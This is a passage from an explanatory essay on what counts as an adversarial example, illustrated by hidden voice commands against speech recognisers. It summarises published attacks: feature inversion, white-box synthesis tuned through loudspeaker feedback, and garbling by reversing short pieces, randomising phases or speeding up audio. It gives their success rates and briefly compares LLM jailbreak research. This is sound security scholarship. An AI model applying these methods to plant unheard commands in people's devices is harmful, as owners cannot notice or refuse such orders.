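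The boundary of A is less clear than the formula suggests. Carlini and colleagues ran two listening tests on the commands from their white-box attack. In the first, they told people that the recordings were of human speech, possibly altered, and paid a bonus for correct transcriptions. They judged that only one of the 377 transcriptions had the meaning of the command. In the second, they placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of people tried to transcribe it. Those who tried apparently took it for speech, even if they could not understand it, and unintelligible speech does not belong in A if one takes the formula literally.

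### Adding "not speech" to the possible answers

The alternative is to keep the comparison of answers and give the oracle one more of them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an oracle that labels every possible input. Those that people can't label go into a "garbage class", written ⊥. Their purpose is mostly to set such inputs aside, since they require a good classifier to match the oracle only where the oracle assigns a proper class. For speech, ⊥ can do more. If it stands for "not speech" and the recogniser's equivalent is an empty transcript, o(x) ≠ f(x) applies to noise as well:

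| Sound | Listener's answer | Recogniser's answer | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recording of the command | "turn on airplane mode" | "turn on airplane mode" | No |
| Song with a hidden command | The lyrics | "turn on airplane mode" | Yes |
| The words "cocaine noodles" | "cocaine noodles" | "OK Google" | Yes |
| Garbled noise | Not speech | "turn on airplane mode" | Yes |
| Ordinary static | Not speech | Nothing | No |

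For the listeners who took the noise for garbled speech, the definition has to allow a further answer, "speech, but I can't make it out". This also differs from the recogniser's answer, but the definition would then awkwardly count a mumbled sentence as an adversarial example whenever a recogniser transcribes it correctly and a human listener can't.

A related objection applies to the garbled noise. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden commands as audio that a voice system recognises correctly and people do not, so it is the listeners who miss the attacker's words. People and machines disagree on either account, but calling this the machine's error means treating human hearing as the standard. That choice is easy to defend for a device that takes orders from its owner, because owners can only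 object to orders they can hear and understand.

### Fooling images

Image researchers met the same problem before anyone had defined an oracle. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used simulated evolution to generate images, hoping to produce recognisable pictures. They altered images at random, kept whichever scored highest for a class, and repeated this over many generations. Within 200 generations, a network that reads handwritten digits typically classified the images as particular digits with 99.99% confidence, although to people they looked like static or abstract patterns. A larger network with 1,000 categories was harder to fool with static, but its median confidence in its labels for regular patterns reached 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

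They called the results fooling images and foresaw that noise could be used against voice recognition. They warned that someone might break into a system by using white noise instead of a voice, without people nearby realising it.

Sources disagree on whether these images are adversarial examples. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) notes that the term has no precise definition and loosely reserves it for inputs that a person would assign to a class. It calls other inputs "fooling images" or "rubbish class examples". Wang and colleagues, however, list Nguyen and colleagues' paper among studies of adversarial examples.

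Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to put fooling images in a class of their own. In each round, they retrained the network with this extra class, evolved new images to fool it, and added those to the training data. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the digit network's training data, but they could still evolve unrecognisable images that it labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On the larger network, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

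But the larger network had learned the style of the image generator rather than what people find unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator by choosing the ones they liked, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. A recogniser trained to reject hidden voice commands could similarly reject a robotic voice that everyone understands. Teaching a machine to use the label "not speech" as people do is an unsolved part of the recognition problem itself, even though adding the label to a definition takes only one symbol.

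Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the cause was how classifiers divide up the space of inputs. Each class gets a region much larger than the area its training images occupy, so an image can be deep inside the "lion" region without resembling any lion. They suggested that a model which also estimates how probable an input is might be harder to fool. Sphinx gives some reason to doubt this, because its Gaussian mixtures estimate how probable a frame's features are for each speech sound, and hidden voice commands have highly probable features even though no human voice would produce their waveforms.

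### When the meaning changes and the transcript does not

People and machines can also disagree because the machine fails to notice a change. Tramèr and colleagues study inputs of this kind, which they call invariance adversarial examples. They begin with an original x that the classifier gets right and look for an x* within ε of it such that

f(x*) = f(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x) and o(x*) ≠ ⊥

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but the classifier still labels it 3. The similarity definition excludes this case because the classifier's label hasn't changed. A disagreement definition includes it because the human label, o(x*), is 5 and the classifier's label, f(x*), is 3.

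Invariance examples are a particular problem for certificates, because even a correct proof can guarantee that a classifier keeps its original answer after an edit has changed the right one. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a proven accuracy of 87% under any change that altered each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the team edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits. For 88% of these images, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the 50.

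In a hypothetical audio version, a recording begins with a short silence, followed by two seconds of someone saying "unlock the front door". An editor inserts "don't" into the silence, in the same voice and at the same loudness, lasting a fifth of a second. The addition has a tenth of the energy of the original speech, so it is a much smaller change than those in the *CommanderSong* songs that worked over the air. A recogniser whose transcript never changed under alterations as large as those in the songs would ignore "don't" and unlock the door.

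A better measure of distance would avoid such cases, but Tramèr and colleagues show that a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard to construct as a classifier that always agrees with people. They call a distance aligned if two inputs with the same label are always closer together than two inputs with different labels. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new input by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

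## Adversarial examples as inputs an attacker designs to cause a mistake

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors, defines adversarial examples by the attacker's purpose, as inputs "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition depends on who made the sound and why, so applying it doesn't require comparing the sound with an original, as a similarity definition does, or playing it to a listener, as a disagreement definition does. The garbled noise and the song with a faint addition both qualify, because someone made each of them to cause the recogniser to err. The plain recording of a command is less clear, because the recogniser transcribes it correctly.

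Goodfellow had earlier used the term more narrowly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reserved it for an input that someone had modified very slightly to cause a misclassification. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges that researchers have no standard definition, but he feels somewhat entitled to promote one because he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

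One of his examples is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading image-recognition model tagged it only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. He hadn't altered the picture, but he counts it as adversarial because he deliberately found a setting that would fool the model.

### Illusions and failed attempts

Goodfellow counts a wrong answer as a mistake even if human perception would lead people to the same answer. People fall for optical illusions, and he would like machines to be harder to fool. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018), which he co-wrote, gives the example of a model that decides whether numbers are prime. People in a hurry will often guess wrong, but the model should still give the correct answer.

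They also point out that if an adversarial example had to produce an answer that differs from human judgement, nobody could make one for humans. They then tried to make some by altering pictures so that ten image-recognition networks would label them as the wrong animal or vegetable. They showed the results to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. In one condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, a person might see an aeroplane, altered so that the networks would label it a dog, and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". Overall, the alterations influenced what people chose.

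In speech, the correct answer is usually what the speaker said. If someone says "cocaine noodles" in a loud bar, and both the phone and everyone nearby hear "OK Google", they are all wrong. The correct answer can't be determined this way for a noise that nobody spoke. Elsayed and colleagues had a similar problem with pictures, because an altered photograph no longer shows a real scene. They used the label people gave the unaltered picture, as the similarity definition does, so they still relied on an original and on human judgement. Goodfellow has a good reason not to treat human error as the standard, but he offers no other general way to find the right answer.

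A failed attempt can also be an adversarial example. Suppose someone makes 200 noises meant to switch a phone to airplane mode, and 30 of them work. The phone's error rate on adversarial examples is then 15%. If only the successful noises counted, the rate would be 100% for every phone, however good. A noise that stops working after a software update is also still an adversarial example, because somebody designed it to cause a mistake. Under a similarity or disagreement definition, it would no longer be one, since both require the machine's answer to be wrong.

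### Attackers choose the cheapest method

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, adopt the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argue that the important thing about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it, not that the input is special in itself.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" questions the security rationale of well over fifty papers on defences. These papers assume much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen ordinary input and may change it by no more than ε in some norm. Many of them cite dangers to real systems, such as a subtly altered stop sign that causes self-driving cars to crash. But calculating such an alteration takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's model. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which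 takes no expertise and always works. Similarly, spammers compose their images from scratch instead of retouching a random picture. A defence against small changes does not stop these simpler methods.

Later work mostly supports them on this point. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it remains unclear how the usual contest applies to deployed systems, and attackers have methods besides adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and lists their recurring problems, including attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients,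 which most published attacks rely on.

Like Goodfellow's apple, the published attacks on speech recognisers come from researchers. They still meet the attacker definition, which requires intent to cause a mistake but not malice.

### Five kinds of freedom

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues divide the attacker's abilities into five cases by how freely the attacker can choose the input. The voicemail example in the table is theirs, and the other audio examples are hypothetical.

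| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Audio illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | Someone corrupts the automatic transcript of an interview by altering the recording, which an editor will compare with the original by ear |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | A pirate speeds up a concert recording to get it past a copyright filter |
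| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that seems real to a person | Someone hides a command in a voicemail message |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries certain content | A scammer records a sales pitch in whatever voice and wording will get past a call filter |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything | A burglar plays noise into an empty house so that the assistant unlocks the door |

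The editor and the pirate's customers each expect a particular recording, so the attacker has to start from it. The scammer, the burglar and the person leaving the voicemail can start from nothing, and their success doesn't depend on how close the result is to an original. The listeners' roles also differ. The pirate's audience wants the pirate to succeed and will put up with obvious distortion, as Gilmer and colleagues observe of people who watch illegal streams of boxing matches. The burglar has no listeners, while the scammer needs listeners to understand the pitch.

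A threat model should also state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers commit to a method before the defender trains a model, the defender can train on their inputs and, according to Goodfellow, usually wins. Makers of voice assistants are in a harder position because they release a device first, and attackers can then adapt to it.

### A command in a voicemail

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a home voice assistant, such as an Amazon Echo, to unlock a security system or make an unauthorised purchase. The attacker uses sound that seems innocent, such as a voicemail message or a television advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a non-suspicious attack. The attacker can build the sound from scratch, but anyone in the room has to take it for something ordinary.

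The classification depends on two assumptions, which they admit might not hold in practice: someone is in the room, and the device carries out the command without a spoken reply. If the Echo announces that it has unlocked the door, anyone in the room will learn about the command despite the disguise. They argue that an attacker who isn't worried about the reply would hardly worry about a suspicious-sounding command either. Such an attacker could play any audio, so the attack would be unconstrained.

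A disguise can still be useful after the device replies aloud, though less so than with a silent device. Someone who hears an ordinary song and then "the door is unlocked" knows that something went wrong but not what caused it, and might blame the device, whereas a burst of static before the reply would make them suspect the sound. Gilmer and colleagues mention a simple protection described in *Hidden Voice Commands*, which is to notify the user whenever the device receives a command. Neither this nor asking for confirmation requires changing the speech recogniser.

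They leave open which sounds are non-suspicious. They ask whether a nearly unchanged recording is much less suspicious than a brief, unintelligible noise, and answer only that it depends on where the device is. Some *CommanderSong* listeners heard the change but blamed the loudspeaker or the radio and didn't suspect an attack. But an unaltered song that starts by itself in a dark bedroom would alarm almost anyone. Because the same sound can be suspicious or innocent, no measure of its distance from an original could determine which it is.

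### Does any attacker need an undetectable change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change and, as of 2018, found no compelling case. Attackers might well prefer such a change, since it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if it didn't work, they could make a larger change or start from a different input.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues replied directly the same year in *AdVersarial* (2018), calling ad-blocking a "perfect example" of a problem that fits the usual assumptions about an attacker. They studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network has particular ads to show, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. It can inspect the blocker's model, which runs on the user's own computer, and it wants the user to notice nothing. The team fooled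 all seven visual detectors they tested. They also altered audio, in a way they describe as imperceptible, to evade AdblockRadio, an open-source program that detects ads in radio streams.

Their case shows that some attackers do have a fixed starting point, but it gives weaker support for indistinguishability. Radio listeners have no clean copy of the ad for comparison, and an ad with a faint hiss still reaches them. The network needs the ad to keep its content and sound professional, which is a looser requirement. Some of the team's own attacks on web pages added visible elements, such as an opaque footer. The case also has little relevance to voice assistants, because someone who wants to hide a command in a song can choose the song.

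### Does every error become adversarial?

Gilmer and colleagues write that in many settings, any error rate above zero implies that adversarial examples exist for a sufficiently powerful attacker. The simplest way to find them is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that an attacker who finds one such input can send it repeatedly. Speech recognisers get many ordinary inputs wrong. Lingvo, for example, made at least one mistake in 41% of ordinary sentences.

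A commentary on the paper, foldl.me's *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, supports most of it but objects to this step. If an adversarial example is just any input the system gets wrong, the term covers every error, and it becomes hard to distinguish a robust system from one that is simply accurate on new inputs. The commentary also doubts that anyone can define a content-preserving change without first working out how people perceive things.

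Taken literally, the attacker definition avoids this. It requires a designer, which leaves out errors that nobody planned, and it includes failed attempts, which cause no errors. But the distinction doesn't help a defender much. Anyone who finds an accidental error can later play the same sound on purpose, so a defender has to worry about every error that an attacker could find. Foldl.me misdescribes the definition but is largely right about the defender's job.

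Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this. They call the errors that adversaries find "still just errors", and they would assume that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes a system less secure. They cite earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. The only way to make the model more robust there was to reduce its ordinary error rate considerably, but nobody had shown that the same holds for real images.

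Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors in a separate passage of the same paper. He argues that, for security, the total volume of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find and repeat them. His own single-step attack, for example, turns each ordinary input into one particular altered copy. These copies make up a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, but most undefended models get them wrong, and an attacker knows exactly how to find them.

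Two speech recognisers can be equally accurate but differ in how useful their errors are to an attacker. If each gets one sentence in a hundred wrong, one might make its errors at random, so that playing a sound again usually produces the right transcript. The other might always transcribe a certain jingle as "unlock the front door", which a burglar could exploit much more easily. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as separate from accuracy because models that outperform people on ordinary inputs can do no better than random guessing on altered ones.

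Improving one can even harm the other. Suppose a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacks, and that attacks make up a share p of all inputs. If every error is equally costly, the defence is worth having when

p·g > (1 − p)·c, or equivalently p > c/(c + g)

If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 3 points and raises it on attacks by 27, it improves overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than a tenth of all inputs. For one defence tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow puts the threshold at about 7.1%. He warns that a stronger attack could shrink the gain, which would raise the threshold. On a phone, unlocking a door for a stranger is far worse than misspelling a message, so a defence could be worthwhile even if attacks were rare.

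### What a threat model restores, and what it costs

A threat model supplies the limits that the bare definition lacks. Let S be the set of sounds that the attacker can supply, and let G be the set of wrong transcripts that would serve the attacker's purpose. The attacker looks for

x in S such that f(x) is in G

If S contains everything within ε of a given recording, the definition covers the usual norm-bounded setting. If S is Carlini and colleagues' set of sounds that people would not recognise as speech, it covers hidden voice commands. A misheard word in a family conversation does not count unless an attacker could have supplied the sound (S) and would gain from the wrong text (G). This answers foldl.me's objection, but only by shifting the difficulty to the choice of S and G, which differs between researchers.

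Their results are then hard to compare. For example, Chen and colleagues checked whether a device obeyed a command, whereas Yuan and colleagues' over-the-air test measured how many of the command's words Kaldi got right. Either measure could suit a real attacker, but we can't tell from the two sets of numbers which attack is stronger.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same loss in research on large language models. They write that resisting changes within a norm limit was necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the limit at least allowed quantitative comparisons. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards, almost always let the attacker write anything.

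They trace the difference to what each system is supposed to do. The right label for a picture depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, and researchers needed to limit changes so that a picture of a cat still showed a cat. Harmful text is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so jailbreaks have no natural limit of this kind. Hidden voice commands are similar, because a phone should never recognize a command in static, whichever recording the static was made from.

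Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that researchers are finally working on real security problems and that norm limits were only a simplified stand-in. They accept that demonstrating a clear and immediate danger is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely, but for scientific understanding they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) takes this narrower approach, keeping to norm-bounded changes because they are well defined for evaluating a defence, although it also lists adversarial T-shirts, hats, glasses and make-up.

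Robustness scores measured within a norm limit are easy to compare but can be misleading. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit. When they ignored the limit and changed only background pixels, the defence failed completely. Drawing a random line across the image caused an error after a median of six tries, without any knowledge of the model. Other researchers had already shown that 18 earlier defences were weaker than first reported, even within norm limits.

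As a more practical test, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of changes that preserve content, training on some and testing on the rest. A speech team might train a recogniser on echoes and changes of speed, then test it on background music and telephone compression. The scores of two recognisers tested this way could be compared without setting any limit on distance. The scores would probably still be too optimistic, because a real attacker can use a kind of change that the team did not think to include.

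## Commands built from noise, with no original

Researchers have used two methods to make noise that a voice assistant will obey. One is to take a recording of the spoken command and remove most of what a listener would use to understand it. The other is to start with only the text of the command and work out a sound that the recogniser will accept. A sound made from text alone has no original, so whether it counts as an adversarial example depends on whether the definition requires one.

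### Rebuilding speech from its features

Vaidya and colleagues presented the first of these methods, feature inversion, at a workshop in August 2015. It takes advantage of how little of a sound the recogniser keeps. The attacker records the command x, computes its features, and then runs the calculation backwards to find another waveform x′ with

MFCC(x′) ≈ MFCC(x)

Many waveforms meet this condition. The software uses noise to fill in the detail that the features leave out. The result is something like a whisper, which is noise shaped by the mouth. People can understand whispers, so the attacker usually has to discard more detail, for example by dividing the spectrum into fewer bands before rebuilding the sound.

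The attacker finds out how much detail to discard by trial and error, keeping more if the recogniser no longer transcribes the command and less if people can still understand it. The search ends with a sound that the recogniser transcribes as the command but people can't understand. This is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the recogniser's transcripts and some listeners.

The team recorded five commands in their own voices, including "OK Google" and requests to open a website, call a number and send a text. Two members listened to about 500 garbled candidates each and shortlisted 105. Paid online listeners then helped the team pick the hardest to understand. Every command they chose worked when played from speakers 30 centimetres away, in a quiet room, to a Samsung Galaxy S4 running Google Now, Google's assistant at the time.

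Vaidya and colleagues scored each listener's transcription by counting the speech sounds they would have to add, remove or change to turn it into the true command, then dividing by the number of sounds in the command. A perfect transcription scores 0. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the plain "OK Google" perfectly. For the garbled version, the median score was 1, the same as for a blank transcription. Listeners' guesses included "cookie coo coo" and "Seek approval".

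The gap was smaller for the longer commands, where one word helps people guess the next. Familiarity also helped, as more listeners recognised the request to open Facebook than the one to open xkcd, a webcomic. These scores are for the hardest of many candidates, so they don't show how often feature inversion hides a command, though an attacker needs only one candidate that works.

### Starting from the text

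Carlini and colleagues, who included all four of the 2015 researchers, then asked what an attacker could do with full knowledge of the recogniser. They first ran feature inversion using the exact details of how Sphinx computes its features. The resulting sounds were no harder to understand than the black-box ones, presumably because any sound that closely follows the features of a spoken command keeps some of what makes the command intelligible.

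The attack on Sphinx no longer imitates a recording. Sphinx's dictionary gives the phonemes of the target phrase. For each portion of a phoneme (beginning, middle or end), Sphinx has eight clusters of feature values, and the attack aims for the centre of one of them, where Sphinx assigns the features the highest likelihood. No speaker needs to have produced the resulting sequence of values.

The clusters also describe how the features change over time, so the attack can't choose each frame independently. It builds the sound from start to finish, and at each step looks for the 13 values that best fit the frames it has already made. It tries all eight clusters and keeps the one that gives the closest fit.

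The next task is to find a waveform with those features. If t is the list of 13 target values, the attack adjusts the samples x of the frame to

minimise ‖MFCC(x) − t‖²

Because frames overlap, 250 of a frame's 410 samples are already fixed when the search reaches it. That leaves 160 free samples to produce 13 numbers, so there are usually many solutions. The search still sometimes misses the target, and the following frames then start from the values it actually reached.

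Carlini and colleagues also shortened the phonemes. In ordinary speech a phoneme lasts for about a dozen frames, and people rely on that length. Sphinx hardly does, because its model lets each part of a phoneme repeat any number of times, or not at all. The team aimed for about a third of the normal length and added frames where Sphinx made mistakes, such as transcribing "okay google, take a picture" as "okay google picture" in early attempts. With the lengths adjusted, Sphinx recognised over 90% of the phrases they generated. The finished picture command lasted about one second.

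These figures are for sound files. To make the sounds work over the air, the team penalised waveforms too abrupt for a loudspeaker to reproduce and built a model to predict how playback would alter the features. Neither was enough, so they put the loudspeaker inside the search. They played each attempt, recorded it, measured the features that arrived, and moved the target by the size of the error:

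new target = old target + (wanted value − received value)

If the target value is 10 and the microphone receives 8, the target for the next attempt is 12. After 50 rounds, Sphinx could transcribe the recording. One command took 32 hours to make, but the process needed no supervision and the file could be replayed indefinitely on the same loudspeaker.

### What the machines and the listeners recognised

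For the black-box tests, Carlini and colleagues played commands in a conference room to a Galaxy S4 (2013) and an iPhone 6 (2014), both using Google's recogniser. The phones were about three metres from the loudspeaker, and recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall played in the background. For the white-box test, Sphinx received audio from a microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, with almost no background noise. The figures for people are the share of transcriptions that had the same meaning as the command.

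| Command | Machine, plain speech | Machine, garbled | People, plain speech | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" (black-box) | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" (black-box) | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" (black-box) | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| White-box commands | Not tested | 82 of 100 | 74% | 1 of 377 |

The black-box method worked most clearly on "OK Google". People understood the garbled version about a quarter as often as the clear one, while the phones recognised both about equally well, since their rates of 90% and 95% differ by only two trials out of 40. The phones recognised the garbled airplane mode command less than half the time, but still about twice as often as people did.

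The garbled version of "call 911" failed because people understood it more often than the phones did, and slightly more often than they understood plain speech. Carlini and colleagues had believed it was unintelligible. They suggested that the listeners, who were all in the United States, may have needed to hear very little to recognise such a familiar phrase. They also put their error down partly to priming, the effect of knowing the phrase in advance. That explanation fits less well, because knowing a phrase normally makes it easier to hear, so priming should have led them to reject good candidates rather than accept a bad one. Their remedy was to test candidates on several rounds of new listeners before choosing one, and an attacker could do the same.

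The machine's score in the last row comes from a single sound, the picture command, played 100 times. It shows that a finished command works reliably on the loudspeaker used to make it, but not how many other commands would work. The evidence from listeners is broader. No one transcribed more than half the words of a white-box command correctly, and three-quarters of the transcriptions shared no words with the command. In the test with a garbled command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of people tried to transcribe the command.

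The count of 1 in 377 depends on how understanding is defined. Because meaning is a matter of judgement, the team also counted how often people got at least half of the phonemes right. By that measure, people succeeded with 10% of the white-box commands, compared with 97% for plain speech. For the garbled airplane mode command, the share was 47%, up from 24% by the first measure. Someone can get half the sounds of a phrase right without understanding it, so the second measure doesn't contradict the first, but it does suggest that people heard more in the noise than the first measure indicates.

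Both measures may still overstate what a victim would catch. The listeners earned a bonus for each correct answer and could replay the recordings, whereas a phone's owner would hear the noise once, without expecting it.

### Four ways to garble a recording

Making white-box commands requires Sphinx's internal parameters and a particular loudspeaker. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues tried to remove both requirements. They targeted the signal processing that comes before the recogniser's model, rather than the model itself, because this processing is much the same in most systems. They altered a recording of a command in four ways.

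The first is to cut the recording into very short pieces and play each piece backwards. Reversing a piece changes the phase of each frequency in it but not the strength. Because the pieces are much shorter than a phoneme, the speech sounds stay in the right order. The listener hears the rapid jumps in the waveform as noise.

The second change sets the phases at random. A Fourier transform represents each frequency by a complex number a + bi, and the recogniser keeps only its magnitude, √(a² + b²). The numbers 3 + 4i and 5 + 0i both have a magnitude of 5, so an attacker can swap one for the other without affecting the features. The third change adds loud tones above the range that the recogniser keeps, which mask the speech for people but are filtered out by the recogniser. The fourth speeds up the recording. Abdullah and colleagues did not expect speed alone to hide a command, but it makes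 the other changes more effective.

They tested 12 systems, ten that transcribe speech and two that identify speakers. Seven were proprietary, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. For every phrase and every system, they found at least one garbled file that worked. This took fewer than ten queries on the proprietary systems, compared with the roughly 1,500 that Chen and colleagues needed to hide commands in songs. The garbled files also worked on DeepSpeech, which learns its own features from the spectrum, so the attack doesn't depend on MFCCs.

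They then played files to seven of the recognisers over the air, with the microphone one foot from the loudspeaker. Six of them received four commands each and transcribed 20 of the 24 completely. The seventh, DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its commands correctly. One of the six, a neural version of Kaldi, recognised none of the commands at first and succeeded only when the team used less distorted ones.

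Abdullah and colleagues showed what the machines accepted, but they ran no listening test. They argued that an online study like the one from 2016 leaves too much uncontrolled, including listeners' age, first language and headphones, and that established research on hearing was a better guide than a small study of their own. They picked the worst-sounding file for each phrase partly by ear, and because they knew the phrase, they faced the same priming problem that the 2016 team had warned about. Research on hearing can explain why such sounds are generally hard to follow, but it can't establish whether people would understand a particular file, and experts had already misjudged "Call 911" as unintelligible.

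Without that information, it's impossible to tell how many of their roughly 20,000 working files are adversarial under a disagreement definition. They also didn't offer a distance as a substitute. They considered the L2 norm the wrong way to measure distortion in audio because it is unrelated to how people hear.

### Do these commands still work?

Few researchers have tried such commands on recent neural recognisers. The latest retest appears to be from December 2023, when Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, made new commands with feature inversion and with several of the 2019 changes. They sent ten of each kind as files to three online transcription services (Google, Amazon and Microsoft), and played ten of each kind from 50 centimetres away to five assistants (Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's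 Cortana). Added up across services and devices, the successes were:

| How the command was made | Online services, from a file | Assistants, over the air |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from features | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Short pieces reversed | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Sped up | 17 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Reversed and sped up | 6 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Random phases | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Recognisers in 2023 could still transcribe many of these sounds, but the assistants rarely acted on them, and Siri and Bixby never did. Wang and colleagues suggest that playback degrades the sound and that assistants are designed to ignore noisy audio so that they don't wake by accident. A separate test supports the second explanation. When the team played ordinary wake phrases over white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, Siri responded to only 20% and Bixby to none.

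The kind of command that works has also changed. "OK Google" was the most successful phrase in 2016, but in 2023 no garbled wake phrase produced an accurate transcript. Longer phrases such as "turn on airplane mode" did well, because a modern recogniser can use some words to infer the rest. People relied on similar context in the 2015 test.

This raises the possibility that the services and human listeners were understanding the same remnants of speech. Wang and colleagues estimated intelligibility with a standard formula that compares an altered recording with the clean one, and didn't test listeners. Commands rebuilt from features scored 0.57, which they took as a sign that people might make out the words. Those with reversed pieces scored 0.42, which gives some support to Abdullah and colleagues' claim that their sounds are harder to understand than the earlier ones. The formula gave no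 score for sped-up commands, probably because they no longer lined up in time with the clean recording. It could not score a white-box command, which has no clean recording for comparison.

The white-box method has no direct equivalent for today's recognisers, because end-to-end networks don't contain Sphinx's clusters or chain of states. An attacker could still adjust samples until such a network produced a command. Carlini and Wagner did this with DeepSpeech, but they began with existing clips of speech or music. *Muting Whisper* (2024) comes closer to building a sound from nothing. It describes a 0.64-second segment that an attacker can place before any speech to stop Whisper from transcribing it. The same segment works across recordings, so it isn't an alteration of any one of them. But it makes Whisper miss speech, whereas a hidden voice command makes a recogniser report speech that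 isn't there.

A proper test on a 2026 recogniser could plausibly give either result. Newer systems use more spectral detail, so a sound rebuilt from their features would also keep more of what people need to understand it. But many of these systems still discard phase, and attacks that reverse pieces of the audio rely on that.

### Does an adversarial input need an original?

Commands made by feature inversion or by Abdullah and colleagues' changes do have an ancestor, the recording of the spoken command. By any norm, it is a distant one. If x is the recording and x′ the garbled version, then

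‖x′ − x‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2 Σ x(n)x′(n)

When noise supplies the fine detail of x′, the samples of x′ have no consistent relation to those of x, so the sum at the end is close to zero. If the two sounds are equally loud, the squared norm of the change is about twice that of the recording, so the change is about 3 decibels above the recording. As with the delayed tone, any limit that allowed a change this large would also allow replacing the recording with silence.

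The garbled command also fails the other requirement of a similarity definition, that the machine's answer differ from the original's correct transcript. The original is someone saying "turn on airplane mode", and the phone transcribes the garbled version as those same words. The change altered what people hear but not the transcript. In that respect the command is like the invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues describe, such as the 3 that people read as a 5 after a few edits. But those examples had to stay close to the original and still mean something to people, and the garbled command does neither.

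The white-box commands seem to have no x to put into the formula. Carlini and colleagues state that their method constructs the sound without starting from a normal command. But Lepori and Firestone (2020), who made new sounds with the 2016 code, describe it in *Can you hear me now?* as processing the output of a text-to-speech program. The original description is more detailed, and none of its steps requires a recording. If the process did use some synthetic speech, these commands would have a distant original, as the black-box ones do, but still no close one.

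Lepori and Firestone point out that under some restrictive definitions their sounds would be misclassifications but perhaps not adversarial ones. They instead adopt the attacker definition from OpenAI's blog post, under which the sounds easily qualify. They also divide adversarial examples roughly into "perturbed" ones, which begin as something meaningful, and "fooling" ones, which are nonsense that a machine classifies as something familiar. Because this division depends on how a person perceives the input, it groups black-box and white-box noises together.

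This is the better grouping. Two bursts of static could sound alike and switch off the same phone, and differ only in whether the attacker started with a recording of the command. The phone's owner would be equally unable to object to either. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), a small study, concludes that assistants are potentially vulnerable to syllables that people find meaningless, which an attacker can say aloud without using a computer. If hidden voice commands count as adversarial examples, the definition can't require an original.

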